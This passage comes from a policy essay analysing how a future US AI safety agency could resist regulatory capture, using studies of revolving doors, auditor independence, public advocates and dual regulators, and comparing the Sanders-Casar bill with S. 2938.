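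The alternative is to make kD smaller. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a legislature worried about capture should lower the stakes, even if the rules then work less well. If a dangerous result cost the company $100 million in delays instead of $1 billion, a $1 million reward would be enough. American aviation law also lowers the stakes. It keeps crash investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also usually avoid a penalty for their own unintentional mistakes if they promptly report them to a confidential system run by NASA.

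The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill makes an official's silence more valuable to a company's owners. If dissolving the company would cost them $500 billion, that silence would be worth at least as much, and kD would be $5 billion. Punishing people for hiding a result has a better effect on this calculation, because it lowers k by making favors riskier for both sides.

Another method is to send several inspectors and reward the first to report. To silence all n of them, the company has to match the reward n times over, so the reward only needs to be

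kD ÷ n

With five inspectors, that is $2 million. The saving holds only if each inspector can find the problem and they don't act as a group. Five former colleagues might not be much harder to win over than one.

Finally, the law can leave officials less to decide. If it forbids every training run above a certain size, regardless of test results, a company gains nothing by hiding a test result from the official who enforces the limit. But such a law also forbids training large models that tests would have shown to be safe.

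The theory does not show how to prevent cultural capture. An official who sincerely agrees with the company doesn't need a favor to stay quiet and would not see the result as something to report, so a bonus would not help. Using inspectors from different backgrounds might help.

### Limits on job moves

A future job is the most obvious favor a company can offer an official, so many reformers want to restrict where officials can work next. Two large studies of American officials support different conclusions about this.

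DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. They measured how tough the lawyers were in each case, for example by whether they named the chief executive as a defendant and how much of the investors' losses they sought to recover. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had on average been tougher than their colleagues, presumably because winning hard cases showed their skill. The researchers found some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

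*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) looked at about a million decisions by patent examiners. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient with other firms they might have wanted to join, especially in years when those firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weak applications through.

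The findings are compatible if officials do whatever impresses a future employer. A defense law firm wants an aggressive lawyer, while a patent firm benefits directly from a generous examiner. An AI agency would have both kinds of job. A tester who found a dangerous ability that others had missed would be more attractive to OpenAI, but a licensing officer could please OpenAI only by approving its licenses. This is an argument for strict limits on where licensing officers can work after they leave, and lighter limits for testers.

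Federal law already limits what officials can do for companies after leaving government, and those limits would cover any new agency. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. They can still go to work immediately for a company they regulated and advise it behind the scenes. Senior bank examiners, by contrast, must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

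A longer ban would keep many of the best applicants away. If someone can earn $200,000 at the agency and $1.2 million at a frontier developer, a two-year ban after leaving costs them $2 million.

### Funding and pay

George Stigler, whose work inspired much of the pessimism about regulators, suggested with Gary Becker in 1974 that enforcement officials be paid more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have something to lose if they were caught taking favors. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found some support for this in Buenos Aires, where they compared the prices public hospitals paid for basic supplies during a crackdown on corruption. Hospitals that paid their purchasing staff better got lower prices, but only once auditing had settled at a moderate level.

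An AI agency can't outbid frontier developers for their best researchers, but Congress could exempt it from the general pay scale, as it has done for the SEC and several bank regulators. The agency could then attract people who are willing to take a pay cut, but not a cut of 80%.

If an agency needs money from Congress every year, companies can also put pressure on it by lobbying Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoids this by drawing its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But this protection depends on continued political support. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw nearly in half, and the Trump administration tried to shut down most of its work.

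Fees from companies are more dependable, but an agency that earns money from each application has a reason to keep applicants happy. A levy on all large developers would avoid that problem because the agency would get the same amount whether it approved or refused an application. At 0.05% of revenue, a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would pay $32.5 million a year, more than three times the current budget of the federal testing center. Larger companies would pay more, so the levy wouldn't burden startups the way a fixed compliance cost does.

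### A public advocate with access to the file

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, proposed adding a public interest group as a third party to the dealings between agency and company. The group would see all the information the agency has, take part in negotiations between the two, and have the same power as the agency to take the company to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the officials. The group might also be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

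More than 40 American states have a similar official advocate for electricity and gas, who argues for consumers when companies ask to raise prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns in states with an advocate. States that created one may have been tougher on the companies anyway, but the result is consistent with advocates helping consumers.

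In Laffont and Tirole's terms, an advocate makes an official's silence less valuable to the company. If the advocate had an even chance of discovering a hidden test result, hiding it would be worth about half as much, and the reward needed to get the official to disclose it would fall from $10 million to $5 million.

An AI advocate would need security clearance and technical staff. Fifty people at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year. Each additional person with access to a model's parameters makes theft more likely, so the advocate might have to examine models on the agency's computers. Choosing the advocate would be controversial, given Erick Erickson's complaint that investors in Anthropic fund many AI safety groups. A group that cared mainly about open models or low prices would push the agency in the opposite direction from a safety group. If groups competed for the role, as Ayres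 and Braithwaite propose, a later government could replace one with another, but an administration could also pick a friendly one.

### Published evidence

If an agency has to publish every result by a fixed date, an official who wants to protect a company must falsify a result rather than withhold it. Publication also lets outsiders check whether the agency treats similar companies alike.

The evidence that publication makes products safer is mixed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data and attributed the apparent fall in admissions to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures.

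Full publication has special dangers in AI. A detailed report on how a model helped design a virus could help someone else design one. Developers could also train their next models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would spoil the tests. An agency could publish the outcome and a general description of the method at once, give the rest to the advocate, and release test questions when it stopped using them.

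### Keeping promotion away from safety

The Minerals Management Service both raised money from offshore drilling and regulated it. Congress had dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power decades earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors and also judged whether they were safe, so Congress split it in two in 1974. The safety half became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the other half went into the new Department of Energy three years later.

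S. 2938, the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would place AI testing in the Department of Energy. The department's expert laboratories and long experience with secrets are good reasons to choose it. But it also promotes AI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to build an AI platform for scientific research, and it has signed agreements to work with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its testers could therefore have to report on their own department's partners.

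A more complete separation would also have a different body investigate accidents. When planes crash, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause and can criticize the Federal Aviation Administration for approving the design. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s to make it more independent. The board can't order companies to make changes, so they have less to gain by influencing it. An equivalent for AI could have investigated the Hugging Face break-in without having to defend any earlier approval of its own.

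The price of separation is that an agency responsible only for safety has more reason to be overcautious.

### State and federal regulators together

State and federal regulators take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient, banks failed more often. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. State officials seemed more concerned about the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

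A second regulator can therefore catch what the first one lets pass. But it matters a great deal whether companies need both regulators' approval or can choose between them. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being captured, independently of the other. If a company needs both approvals, the chance that it faces only captured regulators is

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If it can choose, it needs just one of them to be captured, and the chance is

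1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose their regulator by changing their legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007 so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, would supervise it. Congress later abolished the office.

Requiring two approvals would also block more safe models. If each regulator independently refused 10% of safe models by mistake, 19% would be refused by at least one. Companies would also have to pay for two sets of tests. A cheaper version would leave approval to one regulator and give states the power to inspect and sue. Some companies want a national law that overrides state AI laws. Such a law would remove this check, so it would matter more whether the national regulator was independent enough to do without it.

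### Outside audits

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits add inspectors without adding many civil servants, but auditors who want to be hired again may go easy on the companies they audit.

The best evidence on how to resist capture comes from Gujarat, India, which required polluting factories to hire private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. Some plants chose and paid their auditors as usual, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund,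 and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

A second inspector can repeat a chimney reading, but AI audits will be harder to recheck because they will involve more judgment. The reform would still be easy to copy. Illinois or any other government could collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditor, and have its own staff repeat a sample of the tests.

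Company accounting shows that both auditors and the body that inspects them need protection from capture. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a good reason not to upset its client. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling many other services to companies they audit. KPMG, another large accounting firm, then hired some of the board's staff and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019.

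### A fixed ban or case-by-case approval

A ban gives companies less to bargain over. Under case-by-case approval, a company can offer extra monitoring in return for permission, ask for one more month to fix a problem, or argue that its new model is nearly the same as the last one. Each decision is a chance for an official to give way. If five developers each needed approval for 50 model updates a year, and officials wrongly gave way 1% of the time, the chance of at least one bad approval in a year would be

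1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

People who think one dangerous model could end humanity will find that figure unacceptable, but those who expect smaller accidents may accept a few bad approvals to get the useful models that a ban would forbid.

The United States has tried a fixed ban in food law. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose, and gives officials no power to weigh the benefits. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Congress kept it on sale, and scientists later concluded that the rats' cancers developed in a way that doesn't apply to people.

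Even this ban left officials with some choice, because a strict rule can't force them to start the process that applies it. In 1990 the agency barred a dye called Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it caused tumors in rats. A similar rule applied to food, but the agency did not withdraw its approval of the dye in food until January 2025.

A ban on superintelligence would leave much more to interpretation than a ban on carcinogens. According to the Sanders and Casar summary, the superintelligence ban would cover a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. Somebody would have to decide how much modification counts as easy, since a few days of extra training might be easy for Google but impossible for a university.

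The list of warning signs raises the same problem. Reason interprets the bill as making a system illegal if it shows even one of them. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes one of them, self-modification, as something to look out for. A company's lawyers would prefer the second reading, under which officials would monitor such a system rather than ban it.

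S. 2938 has a different definition of superintelligence, which Congress Docket summarizes as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, outperforms humans across domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. A system that outperformed people at most tasks but worked only when someone gave it a task would probably meet Sanders and Casar's definition but might not meet the one in S. 2938.

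A compute threshold is much harder to bend, because officials can count chips and hours. But someone has to update it as training becomes more efficient, and companies will lobby whoever does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that today's threshold will eventually cover ordinary models from small companies that may be unable to comply.

Congress could combine the two approaches by fixing a few clear prohibitions and letting officials be stricter than the law but not more lenient. For example, it could forbid the release of any model that fails a specified biological weapons test, and require a public procedure for changing the test. Companies would still try to influence the choice of test, but they would have to do it in public, in front of rivals and critics, and could not reopen the question with every new model.

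### What the two bills contain

The one-page summary of the Sanders and Casar bill lists one protection against capture, the independent advisory board. The full bill is more detailed, so it may include protections that the summary omits. The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 is short enough to check line by line.

| Remedy | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as its sponsors summarize it | S. 2938 |
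|---|---|---|
| Limits on job moves | Not mentioned | Missing |
| Protected funding or higher pay | Not mentioned | Missing |
| Public advocate | Not mentioned; a board of experts advises the department | Missing |
| Published test results | Not mentioned | Missing; testing is classified |
| Separate safety body | Present, as a new department | Missing; the program belongs to the Department of Energy |
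| State regulators alongside | Not mentioned | Nothing overrides state law |
| Outside audits | Not mentioned | Partly present |
| Less discretion for officials | Partly present; the ban is permanent but its terms are vague | Partly present; the compute threshold and the minimum fine are fixed |

The advisory board is a weaker protection than Ayres and Braithwaite's advocate. It would advise the department, and the summary gives it no power to see a company's file or go to court. If the department ignored its advice, the public might not find out.

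Two provisions of S. 2938 would help. They would require the Department of Energy to arrange independent outside assessments and "blind model evaluations", which presumably means that testers would not know whose model they had. Blind testing would address the leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, because testers couldn't favor a future employer without knowing which company made the model. However, models tend to have traits that reveal who made them. The larger limitation is that the department has to provide both checks only "to the extent feasible", so a department that was short of money, or friendly with the developers, could decide that they were not feasible.

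Test reports would go to the developer. Congress would receive a yearly plan that analyzes the results, so legislators would have some way to notice if the department was too lenient with a company. The public would have no way to notice unless Congress released the plan.

These gaps matter less in S. 2938 than they would in Sanders and Casar's bill. Officials under S. 2938 can't stop a release, so a company gains less by hiding a bad result from Congress, and modest protections may be enough. Sanders and Casar's department could forbid a product worth billions of dollars or put its owner out of business, so its officials' decisions would be far more valuable to the companies. Because their bill would pause advanced development until the department was ready, Congress could require the job limits, the levy and the advocate to be in place before the department issued its first charter.
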